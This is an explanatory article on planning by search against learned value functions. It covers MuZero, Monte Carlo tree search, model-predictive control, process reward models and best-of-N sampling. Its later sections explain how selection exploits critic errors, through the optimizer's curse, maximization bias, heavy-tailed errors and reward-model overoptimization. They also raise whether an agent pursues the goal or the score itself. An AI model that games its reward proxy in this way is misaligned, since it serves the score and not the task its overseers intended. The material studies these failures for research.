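# Planning by search against a learned value function, and how it exploits the function's errors

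## Background: value functions, critics and planning

Planning by search against a learned value function is a way for an artificial agent to choose its actions. The agent generates possible continuations of its present situation, a neural network estimates how well things will go after each one, and the agent takes the first step of the continuation with the highest estimate. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, works this way, as do many robot controllers and some systems in which a language model tries several lines of reasoning on one mathematics problem. Some of the network's estimates are wrong, and because the search selects for high estimates, it tends to find continuations whose value the network overestimates.

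### States, rewards and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a position on a Go board. An *action* takes the agent from one state to the next, and a *reward* is a number the environment returns after the action. Designers set the rewards so that collecting a lot of reward means doing the task well. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

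The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. Work on language models mostly uses γ = 1, which means no discounting. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is because training aims at the whole answer rather than its individual words.

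The *value function* V gives the return that an agent can expect from a state. This return depends on what the agent does next, so a value is always a value under some policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) defines V in the standard form, as the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s when the agent follows policy π from there on.

Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C, followed by a goal. Each step forward earns a reward of 0, except the step from C into the goal, which earns 1. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always walks forward, V(C) = 1, V(B) = 0.9 and V(A) = 0.81. Each value is the reward for the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the square after it, so the effect of the goal's reward spreads backwards one square at a time. If the agent instead stands still half the time at every square, V(C), V(B) and V(A) fall to about 0.91,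 0.74 and 0.61, even though the corridor is the same.

A table of values would be enough for three squares. Go has far more positions than any table could hold, so the designers train a network to estimate the value of any position, including positions that never came up in training. The network is the *critic*, its estimate is V-hat, and its output for a particular state is the *score*. The *value error* is the score minus the true value, so it is positive when the critic overestimates.

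Suppose that a trained critic outputs 0.80 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.97 for C. These errors are small and harmless under the forward-walking policy. Now suppose there is also a side passage D, which the agent can enter from A but cannot leave, so its true value is 0. If D looks much like C and the training data held no examples of D, the critic may well output about 0.95 for it. An agent at A that moves to the neighbour with the higher score will then enter D instead of B. This would happen even if the critic were very accurate on average over the squares the agent normally visits.

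He and colleagues measure a related quantity, the absolute difference between the rewards that a sequence of actions earns and the rewards that MuZero predicts for it. The absolute value is sensible for judging accuracy, but the sign also matters for understanding search, because an underestimate makes the agent pass over a good option and an overestimate makes it favour a bad one.

### Why an estimate stands in for the outcome

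In Go, chess and shogi, the real reward comes only at the end of the game, too late to help a program choose its tenth move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, treats a loss, draw or win as a reward of −1, 0 or +1 on the final step. A program choosing a move could simulate many games to the end from each candidate, but this takes a great deal of computation, and the result depends on how well the simulated players play. A critic replaces these simulations with one pass through a network.

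In other settings, the outcome can't be observed at all when the choice is made. A language model solving a problem, for example, has no correct answer to check its work against. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines the reward as 1 for a correct and validly reasoned solution. This reward isn't available during the search, so the search has to use a learned estimate instead. An agent that sends e-mails or moves a robot arm may also be unable to undo an action after trying it.

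The case for a critic is much weaker when a program can check a step exactly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes such checks, derived from declarations of what each operation in a program may take in and give out, and objects to learned step-by-step judges because they are opaque and can be gamed. But it also notes that for agents, unlike in mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so this has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. Such an estimate is effectively a value function, so critics seem most necessary in the tasks where they are also hardest to check.

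### Learning and searching

A system of this type computes in two quite different ways. *Learning* changes the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. *Decision-time search* leaves the weights alone and uses the network, as it stands, to compare continuations before the agent acts. After a search the critic gives the same score to the same state as it did before, however long the search took. (MuZero does go on to use the results of its searches as training material, but that is learning again, at another time.)

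Schrittwieser and colleagues took a fully trained MuZero and, without changing its network, let it search for up to ten seconds per move in Go. Its searches during training had lasted about a tenth of a second. It still played as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program whose search uses the true rules of the game.

Besides the critic, such a search uses two more learned parts. One is the *learned model*, which predicts what follows an action and replaces the real environment during the search. AlphaZero did not need one because its programmers supplied the rules. MuZero has to learn its own, and uses three functions. One turns the observation, such as an image of the screen, into an internal state. A second takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the next internal state and the reward. A third takes an internal state and predicts its value and a set of promising actions.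 Training pushes the predicted rewards, values and actions towards the observed rewards and the results of search. It does not require the internal states to resemble anything in the world, and a person generally could not recognise a board position by looking at one.

The *policy prior* is the network's initial estimate of which actions are good. A Go position can allow hundreds of moves, too many to search equally, so the prior determines which branches the search examines and how soon. A good prior can make the search nearly unnecessary. In Atari video games, Schrittwieser et al. found that MuZero played well when it chose moves from the policy network alone, and that extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulated continuations. But when He et al. trained MuZero agents on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, planning performed much better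 than the prior alone throughout training. How much search adds evidently depends on the task. He et al. also caution that the gain need not come from the learned model, because the critic contributes to every search too.

### Process reward models as critics

All of this carries over to language models with little change. In Cinquin and colleagues' formulation, the state is the problem together with the reasoning written so far, and an action is the next reasoning step, which is appended to the text. The language model proposes the steps, so it serves as the policy prior. No learned model of the environment is necessary, because writing a step only adds it to the text, whereas the effect of an agent's click on a web page is harder to predict. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0 otherwise and no discounting, the value of a partial solution under a given language model is the probability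 that this model will finish it correctly.

The critic is usually a *process reward model*, or PRM, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. The older alternative, the *outcome reward model*, learns only from whether the final answer was right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. For the outcome model, they sampled 100 solutions per problem, checked the final answers automatically, and trained the model to predict the results. For the process model, they paid people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and collected 800,000 labels. They then scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is correct. Four steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.81, and lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces it to 0.26.

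A weakness of the outcome model is that a solution counts as a success even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues used each model to pick one answer from a large sample. The system solved 78.2% of held-out competition problems with the process model, while the outcome model did only a little better than a majority vote among the answers. The two training sets differed in size and composition, which confounds this comparison, but a smaller experiment on identical data also favored the process model. Their remark that a system searching with such a model is "only as reliable as the reward model itself" applies to both models.

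A PRM is often not a value function for text, because the name covers at least two kinds of model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers mean a model of whether each step is correct, and others a model of whether the solution will eventually succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, want to keep the name for models that judge present correctness and call those that predict future success value models. The two judgments can easily differ. Rewriting an equation in a true but useless form is a correct step that brings the answer no closer, and an arithmetic error may cancel out two lines later, leaving the final answer correct.

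The confusion arose because human labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labeller with a "completer", a language model that finishes the solution several times from a given step. A hard label marks the step as good if any completion reaches the right answer, and a soft label records the fraction that do. If two of eight completions succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. A stronger completer might succeed seven times in eight from the same step. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on such labels estimates the completer's chance of success rather than the correctness of the step. That chance is almost exactly what reinforcement learning calls the value under a policy, with the completer as the policy.

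Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label. Their PRM trained on 860,000 samples with completion-based labels averaged 65.9% when it picked the best of eight answers across seven benchmarks, against 64.9% for one trained on human step labels. The PRM trained on human labels was better at locating the first wrong step of a solution, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 on a combined accuracy measure. The one-point difference in picking answers is too small to support a firm conclusion, particularly since a plain majority vote scored 66.2%. The larger gap in finding errors is stronger evidence, and it suggests that PRMs learn different things from the two kinds of label.

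This complicates search, because whether a critic has made an error, and how large, depends on what its score is meant to measure. Suppose a step is correct and the PRM rates it at 1.0, but the language model that must continue from there has a one-in-four chance of finishing the solution correctly. The score is right as a judgement of the step but 0.75 too high as an estimate of value. Cinquin and colleagues use another standard, under which a partial solution has value 1 if *any* continuation would complete it correctly, and by that standard the 1.0 may be right.

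### Outcome, forecast and score

The *outcome* is what happens after the agent acts. The *forecast* is the agent's prediction of what will happen, for example that it will be in square D or that the opponent will lose a knight. The *score* is the number the critic assigns to that forecast. The score is also a kind of prediction, but it only estimates future return and doesn't describe events. Either the forecast or the score can be wrong without the other.

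In the corridor example above, the agent correctly predicted that it would enter D, but the critic overrated D. If the learned model had instead wrongly predicted that the side passage leads straight to C, the critic would have given C its score of 0.97, which is about right, and the agent would have ended up facing the same wall. Both mistakes produce a high score and the same outcome, but training the critic more on squares like D would fix only the first.

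In real systems, the forecast and the score can be hard to separate. MuZero's forecast is a sequence of internal states that nobody can interpret, and training shapes those states largely to make the critic's estimates accurate. When a language model solves a problem, there is little to forecast because the partial solution already exists as text. The score has to account for everything still uncertain about the rest of the solution.

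An agent that walks into D because D scored 0.95 leaves two questions open. The first is how search affects value errors in general, and in particular whether looking further ahead would have exposed the wall or only found more squares like D. The second is what such an agent can be said to pursue. Its procedure is a *score-selecting search*, meaning only that it picks the plan its current critic scores highest. An agent that uses this procedure might be trying to reach the goal at the end of the corridor and be mistaken about the way, or it might be trying to get the high score itself, in which case walking into D was not a mistake.

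## How search turns value estimates into a decision

A program that plans with a learned value function collects dozens or hundreds of scores and must reduce them to one choice. The rule it uses determines how much harm a single wrong score can do. AlphaZero and MuZero average scores over a tree of possible futures. Many robot controllers add one score to a sum of predicted rewards, while language-model systems often keep the highest-scoring candidate.

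### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), named by Rémi Coulom in 2006, grows a tree of possible futures one state at a time. The present state is the root, each action is a branch to a later state, and the states at the edge of the tree are its leaves. Traditional versions estimate a leaf's value by playing random moves from it. AlphaZero and MuZero use the critic's score instead.

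A search consists of a fixed number of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation begins with *selection*, in which the program moves down the tree from the root, choosing an action at each state until it takes one it has not tried before. *Expansion* adds the state that action leads to. In *leaf evaluation*, the network outputs a score for the new state and a policy prior over the actions available there. *Backup* then uses the score to update the average value of every action on the path back to the root.

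During selection, the program takes the action for which this sum is highest:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a from state s. P(s,a) is the probability that the policy prior gives to a. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that took a from s, and N(s) is the total for all actions from s. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, and c sets its weight. In MuZero, c starts at 1.25 and reaches only 1.29 after 800 visits.

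Suppose a state has 100 visits. A move with a prior of 0.5 and 49 visits gets a bonus of about 0.125, and so does an untried move with a prior of 0.01. A move's bonus shrinks as it collects visits and grows slowly while the search tries other moves, so the prior matters most early in the search and the averages matter more later.

Adding Q to the bonus only makes sense if the two are on a similar scale. Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. A single greatly overestimated leaf can widen the range used for rescaling and so shrink the differences between all the other actions.

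The result that backup delivers to an action k steps above the leaf is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ V-hat(leaf)

where the r's are the rewards on the way. The program folds G into the running average, so that the new Q is (N·Q + G)/(N + 1). In Go, chess and shogi there is no reward before the end and no discounting, so Q is just the average score of the leaves that the search has reached through that action.

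When the simulations run out, the program chooses a move by visit count rather than playing towards the single best leaf. A move with a very high average value from two visits will lose to one with a decent average from three hundred. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero plays the most visited move in matches and picks moves in proportion to their visits during training. MuZero's Atari version also samples from the counts in training, but increasingly favours the most visited actions as training goes on. If two actions have 60 and 40 visits, their chances of being chosen are 60% and 40% at the start of training, and the first action's chance rises to 84% by the end.

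AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game throughout the tree to compute the position after each move, exclude illegal moves, and detect and score finished games. A checkmate in the tree therefore contributes its true result rather than an estimate. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can query the real environment. Its search does not detect the end of a game and can continue past checkmate, where the network should keep predicting the same value. In MuZero, the value of every leaf and every reward on the path to it are estimates.

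### MuZero's networks and value equivalence

In Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero, the representation function turns observations into an internal state, the dynamics function predicts the next internal state and reward, and the prediction function outputs the score and prior. The representation function runs once per search. Its input is the last 8 board positions in Go, the last 100 in chess (needed to predict draws), and the last 32 screen images and actions in Atari. Each simulation then uses the dynamics and prediction functions at most once each. The dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns one next state even when the real environment could produce several.

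A model that predicts a single made-up state can still estimate an action's value correctly. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0.2 or a state worth 1.0. If the model predicts one state worth 0.6, that state matches neither outcome, but its value equals the action's expected value.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The *Bellman update* of v at state s is the expected next reward plus the discounted v of the next state:

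(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Given a set of policies and a set of functions, a model is *value equivalent* to the environment if it gives the same updates as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. The fictitious state above meets this condition for one action and one set of values. Adding policies or functions can rule out more models, and once the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model meets the condition.

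That would defeat the purpose, because a useful model has to leave things out. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relaxed the condition to require only that the model give each policy its correct value function. Many models can meet this condition even when the set of policies contains every policy. For example, a model can predict anything for the background of an image, provided the background never affects the values. They proved that an optimal policy in any such model is also optimal in the real environment. They also showed, under mild assumptions, that MuZero's training minimizes an upper bound on a model's error in this sense.

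This result requires the model to be right about every deterministic policy (one that involves no randomness). If even one policy is left out and it is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner may miss it. MuZero learns from actions it has taken, and He and colleagues found that its model becomes less accurate for policies that would act differently. Value equivalence is therefore better understood as the goal of MuZero's training than as a property of the trained model.

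### Model-predictive control

A robot's motors can exert any force within a range, so a tree with one branch per action is impractical. *Model-predictive control* compares whole sequences of actions over a short horizon of H steps. The plain version picks the sequence with the highest total predicted reward and ignores everything after the horizon. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use a critic to fill this gap. Their controller looks for the sequence of actions that maximizes

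r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ V-hat(s_H)

where the learned model predicts both the rewards and the final state s_H. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, spell out what V-hat means here. The underlying critic scores a state together with an action, so the controller takes the action that the policy prior would choose at s_H and uses the score for that pair.

The corridor from the background section shows how the terms work. With H = 3 and an accurate model, walking forward from A reaches the goal on the third step and scores 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, all from predicted reward. Entering the side passage D and staying there earns no reward, but the critic wrongly assigns D a value of 0.95, so this plan scores 0.73 × 0.95 = 0.69, all from the critic.

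TD-MPC2 can't try every action sequence, so it draws a batch from a bell-shaped distribution, adds some from the policy prior, and computes the sum above for each. It then moves the distribution towards a weighted average of those that score well, and repeats the process a fixed number of times. In the earlier version of the method, introduced in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), only the highest-scoring sequences enter this average. Since several sequences contribute, one overrated sequence pulls the plan towards itself but usually doesn't determine it.

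The robot then carries out only the first action, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. These observations are the only information it uses from the real environment, so it compares plans without using any real rewards.

The critic's part of the sum may itself combine several numbers. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a planner of this family that keeps a group of critics, picks two at random and averages their scores for the final state. The same plan can therefore get different scores depending on which critics are picked.

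### Best-of-N, beam search and tree search over text

A language model searching for the solution to a mathematics problem has no access to the real reward, so the methods below maximize only the scores from a process reward model (PRM). Unlike AlphaZero, which scores finished games exactly, these methods have no exact score for finished solutions.

*Best-of-N* samples N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. In the notation of *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), this is the solution xᵢ that maximizes PRM(q, xᵢ), where q is the question. The PRM scores each step, so the program first has to combine the step scores into one number. Cinquin and colleagues tried using the last, lowest or highest score, and the average, product or sum of the scores.

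How step scores are combined can change which solution is chosen. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9, and another has 0.8 three times. The first wins if solutions are compared by their last or highest score, while the second wins if they are compared by their lowest score, average, product or sum. Adding steps can also raise the sum, even if the solution is no better.

*Beam search* applies the PRM to partial solutions. It keeps a fixed number of them, called the beam. In each round, the language model writes several possible next steps for each one, the PRM scores the results, and the best form the next beam. With a beam of one, this is greedy search. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the beam holds four partial solutions and the model writes 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so the PRM ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates at every step.

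These searches also differ in the quantity they maximize. Cinquin and colleagues tested one version that ranks partial solutions by their current score and another that ranks them by their total score so far. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes a procedure that returns the completed solution with the highest accumulated score.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as a beam search of width N and depth one, where a whole solution counts as a single step. A deeper beam search selects on the score repeatedly and permanently discards the candidates it doesn't select. If a partial solution scores too low at its third step, the search drops it without finding out how it would have ended.

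Beam search can discard the best answer even when the scores contain no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that it finds a best answer at any width if each score is the exact value of the best possible continuation. This guarantee is lost if each score is instead the average value of the continuations, weighted by how likely the language model is to write them. Suppose one opening step leads to an answer worth 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise to an answer worth 0, while another always leads to an answer worth 0.5. The averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so a narrow beam drops the only route to the best answer. The paper constructs a case in which beam search fails at every width up to 2^(H/2−1), where H is the length of the answer, which is 512 for H = 20.

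Snell and colleagues (2024) tested a variation of beam search called *lookahead search* in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. Before the program chooses which partial solutions to keep, the language model extends each one by up to k steps. The program then ranks the partial solutions by the PRM's score at the end of their extensions. Setting k to 0 gives ordinary beam search.

Monte Carlo tree search also works on text. In the version that Cinquin and colleagues used, the program selects a promising partial solution, has the language model propose next steps, and then has it continue to a finished answer. The PRM scores that answer, and backup averages the score into the value of every step on the path. The search therefore relies only on scores of finished solutions, though these are still estimates. Unlike beam search, it can also return to a branch it passed over earlier.

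### Maximum and average backup

Suppose a program must choose between actions A and B. Action A has four leaves, all correctly scored 0.6. Action B has leaves scored 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.95, but the true value of each is 0.2. The true value of choosing B is therefore 0.4 lower than that of choosing A.

*Maximum backup* scores each action by its best leaf. This gives B 0.95 and A 0.60, so the search picks B. Best-of-N is equivalent to maximum backup. Averaging each action's leaves equally gives A 0.60 and B 0.39, so the search picks A.

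MCTS lies between these, because its average counts a leaf once for every visit and the selection rule steers visits towards high scores. Suppose each of the eight leaves has had one visit, the prior favours no action over another, c is 1.25, and there is no rescaling. The next five simulations all go to A. After these 13 simulations, A leads by nine visits to four, and the program would make the right choice if it stopped. But B's bonus has now grown enough to attract the next simulation, which the rule sends to B's leaf scored 0.95. This raises B's average to 0.50, which attracts another simulation to the same leaf, and so on. After 19 simulations, B leads by ten visits to nine, with an average of 0.73.

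The example assumes that every return to the overrated leaf yields 0.95 again. In a real tree, a second visit goes one step deeper and produces a new score, so the average stays high only if the critic also overrates the states that follow. If it scores them correctly at 0.2, the next visit lowers B's average to 0.35. In MuZero's tree, an error about a finished game would repeat, because the network learns to give the same value however far the search runs past the end. AlphaZero would get the true result from the game's rules on its first visit.

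Silver and colleagues gave averaging as one reason AlphaZero could use a neural network to evaluate chess positions. Earlier chess programs mostly used *minimax*, which takes the maximum at the program's own moves and the minimum at the opponent's. Silver and colleagues argued that minimax carries the largest errors up to the root, whereas errors in an average tend to cancel. AlphaZero played 100 games against the minimax program Stockfish without losing any, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. But the two programs also evaluated positions in completely different ways, so we can't tell from the match how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from averaging. The argument also works best when overestimates and underestimates are about equally common among the leaves the search visits, and the selection rule upsets that balance, as it does for B.

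### The pull of the policy prior

The selection rule looks like something that engineers arrived at by trial and error, and largely it was. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it nevertheless comes close to solving a well-defined problem. Let y be a way of dividing visits among the actions at a state. As the search goes on, the actual shares of visits track the y that maximizes

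Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum on the left is the average value of the actions under y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term on the right penalizes departing from the policy prior P. The penalty becomes infinite if y gives no visits to an action that has nonzero probability under P. Without this penalty, the search would give all its visits to the action with the highest Q.

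The weight of the penalty is λ = c√N / (number of actions + N), where N is the number of simulations. It falls roughly as 1/√N, so the prior's influence shrinks during the search but is still present at the end of a search of normal length. For example, if two actions have equal priors and values of 0.6 and 0.5, and c is 1.25, the ideal solution gives the better action 64% of the visits at 50 simulations and 83% at 800.

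Visit counts are whole numbers, so in a short search they can match the ideal shares only roughly. Grill and colleagues tested this by building a version of MuZero that computes the exact shares and uses them instead of the counts. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two were comparable at about 24. The Ms. Pac-Man result fits their account, but on some other games the exact version kept a clear lead even at 50 simulations.

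The formula also takes the values Q as given, while a search learns an action's value only by trying it. Suppose the prior gives one action a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, and the likely action has an average value of 0.6. MuZero sets the Q of an untried action to 0. After 800 simulations, the unlikely action's bonus is only about 0.37, so without rescaling the search never tries it, however high the critic's estimate would have been. The search therefore avoids value errors that lie behind actions with very low priors, but it also misses any good moves among those actions. To give such moves some exploration, both programs add random noise to the prior at the root when they play board games to generate training data.

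## Why picking the highest estimate favours overestimated options

The search chose action B over action A because a single leaf scored 0.95 when its true value was 0.2. Even when the critic's errors are small and average out to zero, the highest score among many options will be too high on average. This is because a high true value or a positive error can each raise an option's score, and the highest-scoring option usually has both.

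### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three alternatives each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

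The disappointment grows with the number of alternatives. The expected value of the largest of n such errors, m(n), is about 0.56 for two alternatives, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For large n it grows roughly as √(2 log n), very slowly but without limit.

The overestimate is largest when the options' true values are equal or nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice loses little value. With the three true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07, and the analyst picks the best one 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a simulation error that had put the 0.54 at 0.22.

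Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had already described the effect for learned values. They studied Q-learning, a method that trains a critic to score every action in every state. The training target for an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and the program finds that best action by taking the maximum of the critic's own scores. If n actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by an average of

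γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, errors of up to 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the excess is 0.06. Researchers now call this excess *maximization bias*. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to this maximum in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, and smaller in games, where few moves are good. In their simulated robot task, no return could exceed 1, but one type of network often learned values that were 10 or more above their targets. They attributed this to overestimates accumulating over repeated updates. Decision-time search also takes a maximum over noisy scores, but it leaves the critic unchanged, so its overestimate doesn't build up from one search to the next.

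### How much of a high score is real

To see what the curse does to the quality of a choice, the options need to differ in true value. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance T, and the critic adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance S. The scores then have variance T + S, so the highest of n scores averages

m(n) · √(T + S)

An option with score x has an expected true value of x · T/(T + S). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, read this formula as dividing the effort of selection between real value and noise, in proportion to their variances. Of the winning score, a share T/(T + S) is real and S/(T + S) is error. When T and S are both 1, half is error:

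| Options compared | m(n) | Score of the chosen option | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Going from 10 to 100 options widens the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value from 1.09 to 1.77, but the true value of the chosen option also rises by the same amount. More options improve the choice even when the critic is very poor. With S = 9, only a tenth of the winning score is true value, but as the score goes from 4.87 to 7.93, the true value still rises from 0.49 to 0.79.

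So selection for error does not, on its own, make more search harmful. An agent that believes its winning score will be far too optimistic about the outcome, but under these assumptions no other rule based on the same scores would choose better. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, makes the same distinction, saying that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not a bad decision. A search has gone too far only if the outcomes themselves get worse, so a growing gap between scores and outcomes is weak evidence that it has.

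### Errors that make more search harmful

An error that is the same for every option changes nothing, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, because the ranking stays the same. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition for best-of-N. Let u be an option's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true value of options at that rank. The expected true value of the option that best-of-N picks is

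∫ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

As N grows, the weight N uᴺ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, about half of it is in the top 1% of ranks. More samples can make the result worse only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that options there are worse on average than those scored just below them. A drop within the top 0.1% of ranks has little effect until N approaches 1,000. The usual accuracy tests for reward models average over all ranks, so they could easily miss such a drop.

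With independent normal errors, Q never turns down. It can turn down if the errors have *heavy tails*, which means that the probability of an extreme error falls off more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The critic's error is always at least 1, and it exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². (The errors are all positive, but only their spread affects the ranking.)

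A good option scores above 4 if its error exceeds 3, which has probability 1/9. A bad option needs an error above 4, which has probability 1/16. So 64% of the options that score above 4 are good. The share falls to 55% among those above 10 and 50.5% among those above 100. A score of 100 requires a rare, very large error whether the option is good or bad, so it is almost no help in telling them apart. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, 98% of the options scoring above 4 would be good.

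As N grows in best-of-N, the chance that the winner is good rises and then falls. It is 50% with a single random option, about 73% with four options, 68% with ten, 57% with 100 and 52% with 1,000. Between four options and 1,000, the median winning score climbs from about 3 to about 38.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) If errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of options above a score threshold approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have thin enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average above the threshold grows without bound instead. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore undo all the benefit of searching,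 but in the limit they leave the agent no worse off than if it chose at random.

The return to the average can also be extremely slow. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails become thinner as its degrees of freedom increase. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, quality began to fall within 512 samples in every case. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although the theory implies that it eventually falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that training can fail more severely. If scores have heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while hardly changing, by very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-N avoids this failure for a broad class of tails, because the highest score among N samples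 grows only as a power of log N.

Thrun and Schwartz already noted that the assumption of independent errors generally fails for learned critics. A network that overestimates the value of one state will tend to overestimate similar states too. This weakens the argument that errors cancel when a tree search averages its leaves. If each leaf's error has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.71, and adding more leaves barely lowers it.

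Shared errors do the most damage when the options that share them are bad. Suppose 99% of options follow the normal model above with T = S = 1, and the other 1% share a flaw that the critic misreads, so each has a true value of −2 but a score of 6. This flaw adds only 0.08 to the average error. With ten options, usually none is flawed, and the chosen option is worth 0.79 on average. With 100 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, and a flawed option nearly always wins if present, so the average falls to −0.62. With 1,000 it is close to −2. A larger search here does much worse than choosing at random, and the critic's good average accuracy does not reveal this. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a related result for independent errors in step-by-step search over text, but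 similar partial solutions may share errors in the same way as the flawed options here.

Errors can also vary in size. A critic is trained on few examples of unusual states, so its scores there are likely to be less accurate, and options whose scores can be far too high or far too low supply more of the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which true values are standard normal, the error has a variance of 4 for options with true values between −1 and 1, and the rest have no error. The error averages zero at every true value, but a score of 5 almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, because options with a true value of 5 are much rarer.

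Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can make a search do worse than random choice if the errors are largest among the worst options. In their simulations of this case, true values ranged from about −1.7 to 1.7, and the largest decline from the peak was 1.94. The critic's rank accuracy was as high as 83% in one simulation where the search failed.

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the trouble starts. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

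n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

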